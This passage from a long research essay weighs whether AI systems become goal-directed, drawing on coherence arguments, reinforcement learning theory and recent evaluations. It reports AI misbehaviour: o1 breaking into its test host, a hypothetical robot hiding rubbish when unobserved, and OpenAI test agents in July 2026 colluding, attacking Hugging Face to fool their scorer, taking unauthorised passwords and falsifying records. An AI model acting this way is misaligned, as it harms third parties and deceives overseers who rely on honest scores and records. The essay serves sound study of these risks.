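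She says that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years. She is also unsure whether an incoherent creature should want to reform, judged by its own preferences. And the pressure from within doesn't affect preferences that are consistent but strange. A creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days has no inconsistency to fix, though its owner might want to change its preferences after it pays $15 for a ball that the owner had refused to buy at $13.

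A system might also find a simpler fix than becoming coherent, as one commenter suggested. The gym bot could adopt a rule against accepting discounts after upgrades, which would stop this particular loss without giving it a consistent value for morning classes.

Richard Ngo replied to Grace that the argument needs an account of what internal preferences are. He compares expected utility to the health points of video game characters, who die when their points run out. We could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but a person has no definite number of health points. Ngo thinks that expected utility is likewise a clear idea in some formal models, but that we don't yet understand its connection to real minds. Grace suggests in a footnote that a tendency to favour some outcomes across a range of circumstances might count as a preference. This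 again defines preferences by behaviour, so Ngo thinks Shah's objection still applies.

Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a theory of health points would be a great advance if doctors could use it to decide whom to treat first, even if nobody had defined "damage". Ngo accepted this for triage, but said that an engineer who designed an artificial liver to maximize health points would learn nothing about cells or metabolism. He thinks people who reason about AI designs in terms of utility make the same mistake.

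We stipulated what was going on inside the gym bot, but we would have to find out what goes on inside a trained network. We could offer the network morning classes at many prices and in many wordings. If it paid $2 for them in one wording and gave them up for $1 in another, we could call it inconsistent, but only by assuming that the wording doesn't matter to it. This assumption is usually reasonable, but it is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said an observer needs.

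Shah and Grace disagreed only slightly. Grace distinguished weakly having goals, or having some drive towards something at least some of the time, from strongly having them, or pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that coherence gives a system with weak goals a reason to move towards strong ones. He doubted the earlier step, from being intelligent to having even weak goals. He thought it questionable whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about anything, and could imagine superintelligent expert systems that didn't. Grace then summarized the debate for AI Impacts, and Shah told her the summary looked good. So coherence tends to strengthen a system's goals, but only after something else has given it preferences.

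### What training on outcomes removes

Training could be what makes systems goal-directed. In 2026 a defender of the coherence argument responded to Shah's essay that training on later outcomes would remove any preference for going in circles. The defender added that this is why OpenAI's agents could break into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, since agents with arbitrary preferences about each small step would have been too incoherent to do it.

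Another commenter replied that this supplies the premise that outcomes matter to the system, and that Shah's point was only that the premise is needed. The commenter accepted training as a reason to believe it, especially reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check. They expected powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but said that no theorem rules out systems that don't, and that people trying to design safer systems can make use of this.

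The two commenters agree about how training works, and they differ over whether the premise about outcomes was part of the coherence argument all along. The reply seems right about the logic, because the theorems apply equally to a system that cares about outcomes and to one that doesn't. How much training removes is a separate question, and the update rule in a basic form of reinforcement learning helps to answer it:

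$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a\mid h).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\alpha$ for the size of the adjustment, $R$ for the reward the system received and $b$ for its average reward. The last factor is the direction in which to change the parameters to make action $a$ more likely after history $h$. Suppose a system makes the circular fruit trades half the time, losing three cents, and otherwise refuses and loses nothing. Its average reward $b$ is then −1.5 cents. $R-b$ is −1.5 after the circular trades, so the update makes them less likely, and +1.5 after a refusal, so the update makes refusing more likely.

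If two actions always earn the same reward, however, the updates cancel out on average. Training therefore exerts no steady pressure against a habit that doesn't affect reward, such as twitching in a particular order while waiting for the next parcel. It also can't penalize a preference that never affects behaviour during training. It removes only the odd preferences that reduce reward in the situations it covers.

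Someone had suggested a more precise version of this idea years earlier. It puts two histories in the same class if no optimization process in our world is likely to favor one over the other, and it lets utility functions assign values only to classes. No process in our world is likely to favor one exact order of a robot's twitches over another, so no utility function of this kind can single out one order. This restriction makes the coherence claim informative, but Ngo replied that coherence arguments add little once we rely on facts about which goals to expect.

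Whether training produces goal-directed systems also depends on what developers reward. They can grade how a system does a task as well as the result, for example by rewarding it for asking before it deletes a file. This training would give the system a preference about the steps it takes.

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguished preferences about the future state of the world from other kinds, and argued that a capable system could have both. Many ordinary human goals are of the second kind. Ngo's example is wanting to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at the end of that period would not show whether the author had succeeded, because the records might be lost or false. Similarly, a system might want to finish a project and also want people to remain in control throughout.

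One critic told Byrnes that it isn't enough for such a mixture to be possible. Someone also has to specify how the system trades one preference against the other, and the result might be so complicated that training is unlikely to find it. The parcel robot shows why the trade-off matters. Disabling the timer lets it sort 99 parcels instead of 10, so a penalty worth 50 parcels wouldn't stop it, but a penalty worth 100 would. In a shift of 1,000 minutes, though, disabling the timer gains 989 parcels, and the penalty of 100 would no longer stop it. A flat prohibition would avoid this problem, but it would also have to cover every other way of keeping the power on.

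Byrnes says he has no complete solution, and he describes two arguments for expecting a mixture not to last. Systems with preferences only about outcomes might outcompete the others, or a system's preferences about outcomes might win out over its other preferences as it reflects on them. Both arguments are forecasts that don't follow from the update rule.

### Reward and goals

Even if training rewards an outcome, the system might not end up pursuing that outcome or reward itself, as Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In the update rule above, reward only determines how strongly to reinforce whatever the network just did, and the network does not have to represent or seek it.

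Turner imagines people training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the patterns active in the robot's network at the time, which concern rubbish, bins and its own arm. Later the robot learns that it could press the button itself. Doing so would train it to press the button more often, but Turner argues that it has no reason to start, because its past training strengthened no patterns concerned with the button.

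This undermines the simple argument that a trained system must want reward because the reinforcement learning algorithm maximizes it, but it doesn't show that trained systems lack goals. The robot could come to want clean floors and plan how to get them, or it could acquire many habits that work in the rooms where it trained.

One reply is that the argument depends on the type of algorithm. DeepMind's MuZero, which plays board games and video games, learns to predict rewards and then searches for moves that lead to a high predicted total. A system of this type does choose its actions by predicted reward, though its predictions might be badly wrong in situations unlike those it trained on.

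Another reply is that a long period of training can select for robots that cheat when they aren't watched. Suppose that in 5% of episodes the person with the button can't see behind the sofa. A robot that hides rubbish there gets its reward in those episodes with less work than an honest cleaner. If it also cleans properly whenever someone is watching, it does at least as well in every episode, so training favours it. Turner's answer would be that training can only reinforce patterns that occur, and a robot that never considers what the observer can see never starts hiding rubbish. That seems a good answer for a simple robot, but it is weaker for a language model, which has read a great deal about how people train and grade AI systems before its own reinforcement learning begins.

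*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats the pursuit of reward as one of several motives that could do well in training. A system might also pursue some long-term goal and earn reward as a means to it, or have a mix of narrower drives that together happen to score highly. Training on outcomes therefore tends to produce behaviour that achieves those outcomes. It is harder to predict which motive will produce that behaviour, and the different motives could lead to very different actions once training ends.

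### What people want to build

In *Will humans build goal-directed agents?* (2019), Shah considered the claim about demand. People want machines that help them achieve their goals, so it seems natural that they would build machines with goals. Shah answered that giving that help only requires the person and the machine together to pursue the goal. The person could decide each morning what the machine should do, and the machine would never plan beyond that day. He didn't claim this was safe, since a very powerful planner could do a lot of damage in a day.

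Shah took more seriously the argument that pursuing goals lets a machine find solutions nobody has thought of. AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol surprised expert players, and searching for actions that achieve a goal is one of the few known ways to exceed human performance. Shah thought this was a good argument but wanted researchers to look for alternatives, such as a system that has learned to reason like a person and can do it for much longer.

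Progress in reinforcement learning was another reason to expect AI systems to have goals. But the systems of 2019 mostly repeated behavior that had worked before, and they trained in separate episodes, so any goals they had might extend only to the end of an episode. Shah also gave little weight to the observation that the intelligent creatures we know of have goals, because humans are nearly the only example.

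He later became more inclined to expect goal-directed systems. He explained that when he wrote the essays, he doubted that simply scaling up deep reinforcement learning would lead to human-level AI, but he had since come to think it more likely. It still wasn't clear to him that this approach would produce systems with goals. However, he has said that people are likely to build goal-directed systems, for reasons to do with people and technology.

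Demand gives a fairly strong reason to expect systems that carry out assigned tasks without constant help. The products that companies now sell as AI agents fit this forecast. But customers who want a task finished usually also want a system that stops when they tell it to. Demand doesn't explain why a system would resist shutdown or pursue something its owner never asked for. Explaining that requires a further claim, either that developers will try to build obedient systems and fail, or that competition will push them to accept less control than they would like.

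### Success on long tasks

Nate Soares argued in 2023 that wanting things comes with being able to complete long tasks. He was replying to people who saw language models as evidence against older warnings about AI risk, because the models were clever but didn't seem to want much. Soares pointed out that the models were also bad at long projects, and said this was nearly the same fact as their not seeming to want much.

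By "wanting" he meant that a system observably keeps turning back towards a target whatever gets in its way. He made no claim about feelings. The world is large and surprising, so a long project constantly runs into unforeseen obstacles, and the way to finish it is to be good at overcoming obstacles in general.

Some arithmetic shows why length matters. Suppose a project has 200 steps and each has a 1% chance of going wrong. A system that follows a fixed plan, and fails as soon as any step does, finishes with probability

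$$0.99^{200}\approx 0.13.$$

If a system can recover from 95% of setbacks, its chance of an unrepaired failure drops from 1% to 0.05% a step, and it finishes about 90% of the time. Recovery would make much less difference on a ten-step project, because a system without it would succeed 90% of the time and a system with it 99.5%.

Soares's definition is close to the goal-pursuit reading, which makes his claim nearly true by definition for tasks full of unforeseen obstacles. The claim is less clearly true for tasks whose obstacles someone can foresee. For example, a robot can get out of a maze of any length by keeping one hand on the wall, provided that all the walls connect to the outer one. The robot needs no concept of an exit to follow this rule, but if it starts beside a free-standing block, it circles the block forever. How far rules like this can go in science or business is an empirical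 question.

The claim also leaves open what a system steers towards. A system could be very persistent about finishing a report by five o'clock and then do nothing. Even before five, it might work around a broken printer but stop when told to. Whether it would instead treat the instruction as an obstacle depends on what its training rewarded and how that generalizes.

Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument at greater length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training on many hard problems strengthens whatever helps with all of them, including persistence and the habit of looking for another way. They describe a test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to retrieve a secret file from a server that, because of an error, wasn't running. Although nobody had trained it for this particular situation, the model found a way into the system that hosted the test and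 used it to start the server with a command that displayed the file.

They then argue that such a system will end up wanting something its developers never intended, much as natural selection favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, and people went on to invent sweeteners with no calories. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book relies on vague theoretical arguments and lengthy analogies instead of evidence. This objection is fairer about strange final goals than about persistence, which anyone can observe. But o1 persisted at the task it had been given, so the episode supports a tendency towards wanting in Soares's sense and provides little evidence about what more capable systems would want.

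### Capability without goals

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future in which AI becomes superhuman without becoming a single agent. He expects developers to produce many services, each built for a particular kind of task and limited in time and resources. A translation service could know a vast amount about the world, because good translation requires it, and still do nothing but translate. People could even improve AI by using many tools to design better ones, without any system that has the goal of improving itself.

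In a discussion of his essay on coherence, Shah suggested that a system could find plans for people to carry out without necessarily pursuing resources itself, giving Google Maps as an example. A reviewer answered that Google Maps plans within a model that people gave it, so it doesn't show what general systems would be like. The reviewer argued that a generally intelligent system has to build its own model of the world, and that any sufficiently good model will include the fact that resources and influence are useful. Even if so, knowing that resources are useful isn't the same as seeking them. The reviewer's more practical worry was that a system which leaves much of the planning to its user would be too weak to compete.

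Services can also form a goal-directed system when combined. Suppose a company connects planning, programming and testing services, and has the planner try again whenever a test fails. The combination keeps pursuing a working program after each failure, so it meets Soares's definition of wanting, even if each service only answers the requests it receives.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a similar proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system could help human researchers and check actions proposed by AI agents. For example, if it estimated a 3% chance that an action would cause serious harm, a rule with a 1% limit would block the action.

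A predictor like this might acquire something like a goal by accident. If it forecasts that a bank will fail and depositors read the forecast, the forecast may cause the failure. Training that rewards accuracy could then favour forecasts that cause what they predict. Developers could avoid this by scoring only forecasts that nobody acted on, though this would leave fewer forecasts to learn from.

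It is harder to stop someone from building an agent around a predictor on purpose. For any outcome $G$, one line of mathematics is enough:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a P(G\mid h,\ \text{take action } a).$$

A program with this line uses the predictor to estimate how likely $G$ is after each available action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. If $G$ is that at least 50 parcels get sorted, the predictor correctly rates $G$ as impossible if the timer is left alone and very likely if it is disabled, so the program disables the timer. The combined system has an instrumental drive even though the predictor alone had no preference about parcels or timers.

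These proposals are good evidence that great capability in a particular field doesn't logically require goals, but they don't show that developers will build only systems without goals. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that they won't, because a system that acts for itself is faster than one that waits for a person, and a system that can choose its own experiments and calculations also learns better. The speed advantage depends on how often a person needs to check the system's decisions. If a project involves 400 decisions and each takes ten minutes to review, reviewing them all adds about 67 hours. If only ten could do serious harm and people can identify those in advance, reviewing just those ten adds less than two hours.

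## What tests of current AI systems show

Companies already build and sell AI agents, so researchers can test some of these forecasts on real systems, mostly language models. Interpreting the tests requires knowing where the system's goal came from. If a model's prompt, the text it receives at the start, tells it to build the tallest tower it can and it works hard at this, it is pursuing a goal that someone gave it. If it kept trying to build towers when later prompts asked for something else, it would be holding a goal across contexts. A useful product has to pursue goals from its prompt. Many warnings about AI concern goals that a system holds across contexts, although a system can also do harm by pursuing its assigned goal too far.

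### Effort on an assigned task

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability, or because it has the ability and doesn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations, which most earlier measures, including that of MacDermott and colleagues, don't do. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses its capabilities to achieve a given goal:

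$$GD=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{capable}}-R_{\text{random}}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average result of choosing actions at random, and $R_{\text{capable}}$ is what the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. The score is 1 if the model fully uses its abilities and 0 if it does no better than chance.

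In the simplest task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. With five blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the tallest pair 17.5. Suppose a model's measuring ability should let it average 17, but it averages only 16.5. Its score is its actual gain over a random pair divided by the gain its measuring ability should allow, or $1.5/2=0.75$. A model that is worse at measuring and could average at most 16 scores 1 if it does average 16, even though its towers are shorter.

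To estimate $R_{\text{capable}}$, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately, for example by asking a model only for the height of one block. They then simulated what a model with those abilities would achieve on the whole task. A second task gave the model the heights and required it to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third task also required building the towers, in an environment that replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined everything, including measuring the blocks.

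The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most didn't make full use of their abilities on every task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and given the margin of error, they may have made full use of theirs. The usual problem was careless measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and started building anyway. One of its readings was 11.32 centimetres, which is taller than any block could be.

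Encouragement helped Gemini 2.0 Flash a little. It built taller towers when its prompt told it to "really go for it" and shorter ones when the prompt said its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait. Except for the Gemini models, the ranking also largely matched the models' persistence in another test, in which a tower of up to 15 blocks collapsed partway through and the model could either rebuild it or give up.

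However, a system can get the highest score, 1, without being an agent in the goal-pursuit sense. A script that measures every block three times and stacks the two that seem tallest would score 1, because it measures just as carefully in the full task as it does when measuring is the whole task. But it would have no other plan if the stacking failed. The score measures diligence, and the tests with random disturbances and collapsing towers are better evidence of goal pursuit because a model has to recover when something goes wrong to do well in them.

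A low score doesn't show that a model has no goals either. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would discourage them from measuring a block ten times. The experiment also tests only the goal given in the prompt. It leaves out models that reason at length before answering, because they often made up the environment's replies. We therefore can't assume that the results apply to the models of late 2026.

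### Inside a model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model chooses its actions by testing its behaviour and examining the network itself. The model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, received a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from having no internal walls to being full mazes.

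The model made the best available move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This rules out simple habits such as a preference for moving right. The model's moves change when the way to the goal changes, as they must if it is pursuing the goal.

In another version a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in all 100 runs, so it can take a step that is useful only as a means to its assigned goal. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Three quarters of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When a grid had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67% of the time. It also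 reached the goal 71% of the time, compared with 76% on the same grid without a key.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its tendency to collect keys didn't come from its instructions. To find out whether this is a goal or just a habit, we could put the key behind a wall and see whether the model takes a long detour to get it. If it collects keys only when they are nearby, it isn't pursuing them in any strong sense.

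The researchers also used probes, which are small programs trained to extract information from a network's internal activity. One probe identified what was in each square with about 70% accuracy. Even on the largest grids, its best guesses for the positions of the goal and the model were on average less than two squares off. With the probe's output, the researchers could judge each move against the map that the model seems to have. If the goal is straight ahead but the internal map places it further left, moving left is wrong on the real grid but correct on the internal map. On average, 58% of the model's mistaken moves were correct on the map extracted by the probe.

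Some of this agreement must be luck, though. On a grid with few walls, two of the four moves usually bring the model closer to the goal, so even a wrong map will make many mistakes look sensible. Across all moves, about 87% fit the real grid and 82.5% fit the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues think the decoded grid fits less well because the model's internal map is blurred, while their analysis forced it to place the goal in a single square.

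Another probe tested for plans. After the model had reasoned in writing, the probe predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. This suggests that the model already had some information about later moves, but a probe that detected only that the goal was far to the right could also beat guessing by predicting "right" five times.

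We also don't know whether the model uses the information the probes find. Changing its internal activity at a single layer had little effect on its moves, and Arghal and colleagues had to change every layer at once to alter them. Any system that reads a map is likely to register where the goal square is, whether or not it is trying to get there. A more informative test would give the model the same map with different instructions, such as to avoid the goal square, and check what changes inside it. The study shows that a fairly small language model can steer towards an assigned goal for a few dozen moves, but it doesn't test whether the model holds any goal across contexts.

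### Consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that a model has without a prompt assigning them. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. The models had to answer "A" or "B". By asking many times and in both orders, the researchers estimated how likely each model was to choose one outcome over another. They then gave each outcome an average utility and a variance, choosing the numbers that best fit these estimates. If two outcomes have average utilities $m_1$ and $m_2$ and variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, the model should choose the first with probability

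$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{v_1+v_2}}\right).$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below $z$. For example, if the parrot has an average utility of 1, another outcome has an average of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

The utilities fit larger models' choices better. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, in which it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. These results are evidence about the models because the utilities apply to a fixed list of outcomes, so the models could have failed the tests. Shah's utility function, by contrast, fits any behavior because it gives a point for whatever the system does.

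A program that stored a number for each of the 500 outcomes and always picked the outcome with the larger number would pass the consistency test perfectly without pursuing anything. The results therefore support the utility-representation reading only for models' stated preferences over outcomes. A language model could become consistent by learning which outcomes people usually describe as better. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another, and they suspect the reason is that the models learned from much of the same text.

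Researchers came closer to testing goal pursuit when they asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, even though the utilities were estimated from a different kind of question. However, a model can name a painting without giving anything up or overcoming any obstacle.

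Averaging over the two orders also makes the preferences look more consistent. Suppose a model picks option A 90% of the time when A is the parrot and 70% of the time when A is the alternative. It chooses the parrot in 90% of trials in one order and 30% in the other, for an average of 60%. That counts as a mild preference for the parrot, although the order of the options affected the choices more than their content did. Mazeika and colleagues treat order effects as noise and report that larger models are more consistent across different ways of asking. Averaging is a reasonable way to measure an average preference, but a system in use usually sees its options in only one order.

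We should be especially careful with the paper's most striking numbers. Mazeika and colleagues calculate that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To get such rates, they fit the utility of $N$ lives with a curve of the form $a\ln N+b$ for each country. If $a$ is the same for two countries, outcomes with $N_1$ and $N_2$ lives have equal utility when

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2}=e^{(b_2-b_1)/a}.$$

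If $a$ is 0.2, a difference of only 0.46 between $b_1$ and $b_2$ gives a ratio of ten, and an error of 0.1 in that difference changes the ratio by about 65%. A flat curve therefore turns small differences into large exchange rates. GPT-4o may also answer no when someone asks directly whether it has such a preference, so it isn't obvious which of its answers should count.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for signs of instrumental drives. Larger models assigned lower utility than smaller ones to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force. Models moderately favored other kinds of power, but this preference didn't grow with scale. Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their preferences had reversed. This resembles the drive to preserve goals, but Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that the models resist being changed. A model that prefers fewer deaths might rate a future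 in which it prefers more deaths as bad simply because that future sounds bad.

A system whose preferences are consistent at any one time may still not stick to its plans. GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later closely fit a hyperbolic curve, in which an amount $M$ that arrives in $t$ months is worth $M/(1+kt)$. If $k$ were 0.1, the model would prefer 1,000 dollars today to 1,500 in ten months, which would be worth only 750. But it would also prefer 1,500 dollars in thirty months, worth 375, to 1,000 in twenty, worth 333. If it acted on these preferences, it would plan to wait for the larger sum, then take the smaller one when twenty months had passed.

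### Systematic and random errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* takes its name from a theory that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023. He suggested that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour tends to become less coherent and harder to describe by a single goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) tests this idea on AI systems by dividing their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

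Bias is the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance is the tendency to make different ones. Suppose the right answer is 10. A system that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A system that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, because the system's average answer is correct. The share of the error that comes from variance is called "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second.

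The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. The effect of model size differed between experiments, but larger models were less coherent in several of them. In an artificial environment, variance became the main source of error as models grew. If this pattern holds for more capable systems, their failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong objective.

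This is compatible with the finding that larger models have more consistent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues averaged many short answers, and averages can be stable even when individual long runs go wrong in different ways. Variance can also make up a larger share of a system's error even as both bias and variance fall. If bias squared falls from 8 to 1 and variance falls from 2 to 1, the share due to variance rises from 20% to 50%.

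The share also doesn't show whether a system has a goal. A calculator with a faulty key makes the same mistake every time, so all its error is bias, but it isn't pursuing a wrong answer. A system can also pursue one outcome by different routes. If the parcel robot disabled its timer in a different way in each of five runs, its actions would vary a lot, but the result would be the same. To look for goals with this method, researchers would have to measure the variance in outcomes as well as in the steps.

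### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI to investigate. They reviewed about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and written, with AI agents doing most of the reading. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence so far about goal pursuit outside a laboratory game.

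OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents cybersecurity exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone and exploit a particular weakness in a particular program. But perhaps 30 to 40% of the exercises were impossible, which nobody had intended. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent".

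METR infers that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to pass them on impossible exercises. They could already work out the answers, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI hadn't included such a check, so the agents would have passed if they had just handed in their answers. The attack makes sense only in light of what they believed about the scorer, which makes it more plausible that they were choosing actions by their predicted results.

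The agents also persisted when conditions changed. After concluding that the intended route was impossible, they tried several ways of deceiving the scorer. When one of them found a way into Hugging Face, over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been exchanging messages for some hours joined in. One of the main organizing agents hoped to find something there that would help with the exercises, and seems to have lost interest when it didn't. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of its allotted budget. Unlike Russell and Norvig's dung beetle, many of these agents changed their methods when the old ones stopped working. They also acquired access and passwords that nobody had given them, because these seemed useful. This is an instrumental drive for resources in a real system, and the agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was outside their assigned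 task.

It is less clear which outcome the agents were pursuing. The aim of passing their own exercise explains much of what they did, but to help the group, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances. Some of them had little to lose, because they were nearly out of budget or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Others may have been following orders. Agents regularly assigned work to one another, and an OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Levine describes hundreds of agents as adopting a goal that another AI agent supplied. If that is right, they received the goal much as they would receive one in a prompt, except that no person had approved it. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the plan malicious.

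The incident therefore provides good evidence that agents can pursue an outcome flexibly for several days, but little evidence that they hold goals across contexts. All the agents METR studied were working on the same kind of exercise, and METR didn't investigate whether the models behave like this elsewhere or how training produced the behaviour. The project did continue after some agents stopped working on it. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another with a larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. But notes can pass a goal from one agent to the next even if no agent would have pursued it without reading them.

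We also can't tell whether the agents would have resisted shutdown. Early on 12 July a large group of them stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. They don't seem to have known this was coming, so they had no chance to prevent it.

The basic facts are more certain than the agents' motives. METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents whose records it was reading. Some agents had falsified parts of their records. METR found small-scale tests of falsification in about 7% of the records it examined, and it couldn't rule out having missed subtler cases. When agents gave written reasons for wanting to alter the records, the stated aim was always to fool the scorer, not people.

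### Anecdotes and controls

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warn against reading intentions into stories like this one. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in the animals, relied heavily on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory to test. For example, a chimpanzee called Nim seemed to form sentences in sign language until his trainers studied the video recordings and concluded that he was often copying his teachers.

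The Hugging Face incident is more than an ordinary anecdote because it involved 533 agents and left a long written record, but it was a single event without a comparison group. The agents were mostly copies of the same model and were reading the same messages, so they don't count as independent observations. Their written reasoning is useful evidence, but a model that has learned from human writing can also write like a determined conspirator because those words fit the situation.

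Controlled experiments could separate the possible explanations. Researchers could recreate the situation in a sealed simulation and change one thing at a time:

| Change | If the agents want to pass | If they follow other agents' orders | If breaking into systems is a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| They learn that the scorer accepts any correct answer | They hand in the answer and stop | They continue while orders arrive | They continue |
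| No other agent sends orders | They look for other ways to pass | They don't join an attack | They continue |
| Their exercise is solvable | They solve it | They join an attack if ordered to | They continue |

The researchers would write down their predictions before the experiment, and people who didn't know which version an agent had received would then classify its behaviour. We already have some informal evidence about solvable exercises. METR reports that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible exercises, which fits a desire to pass better than a habit of breaking into systems. However, agents with impossible exercises may also have run for longer and had more chances to find the message board.

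To test for a goal that a model holds across contexts, researchers would have to remove the exercise altogether. They could give the same model ordinary office work, leave information about the scorer where the model might find it, and see whether it still tries to influence its scores. They would need many runs, because even 300 independent runs without an attempt would give only about 95% confidence that the true rate was below 1%. A rate of one in a thousand would still mean about 20 cases among 20,000 agents, and in July a single agent started the message board that hundreds of others went on to use.
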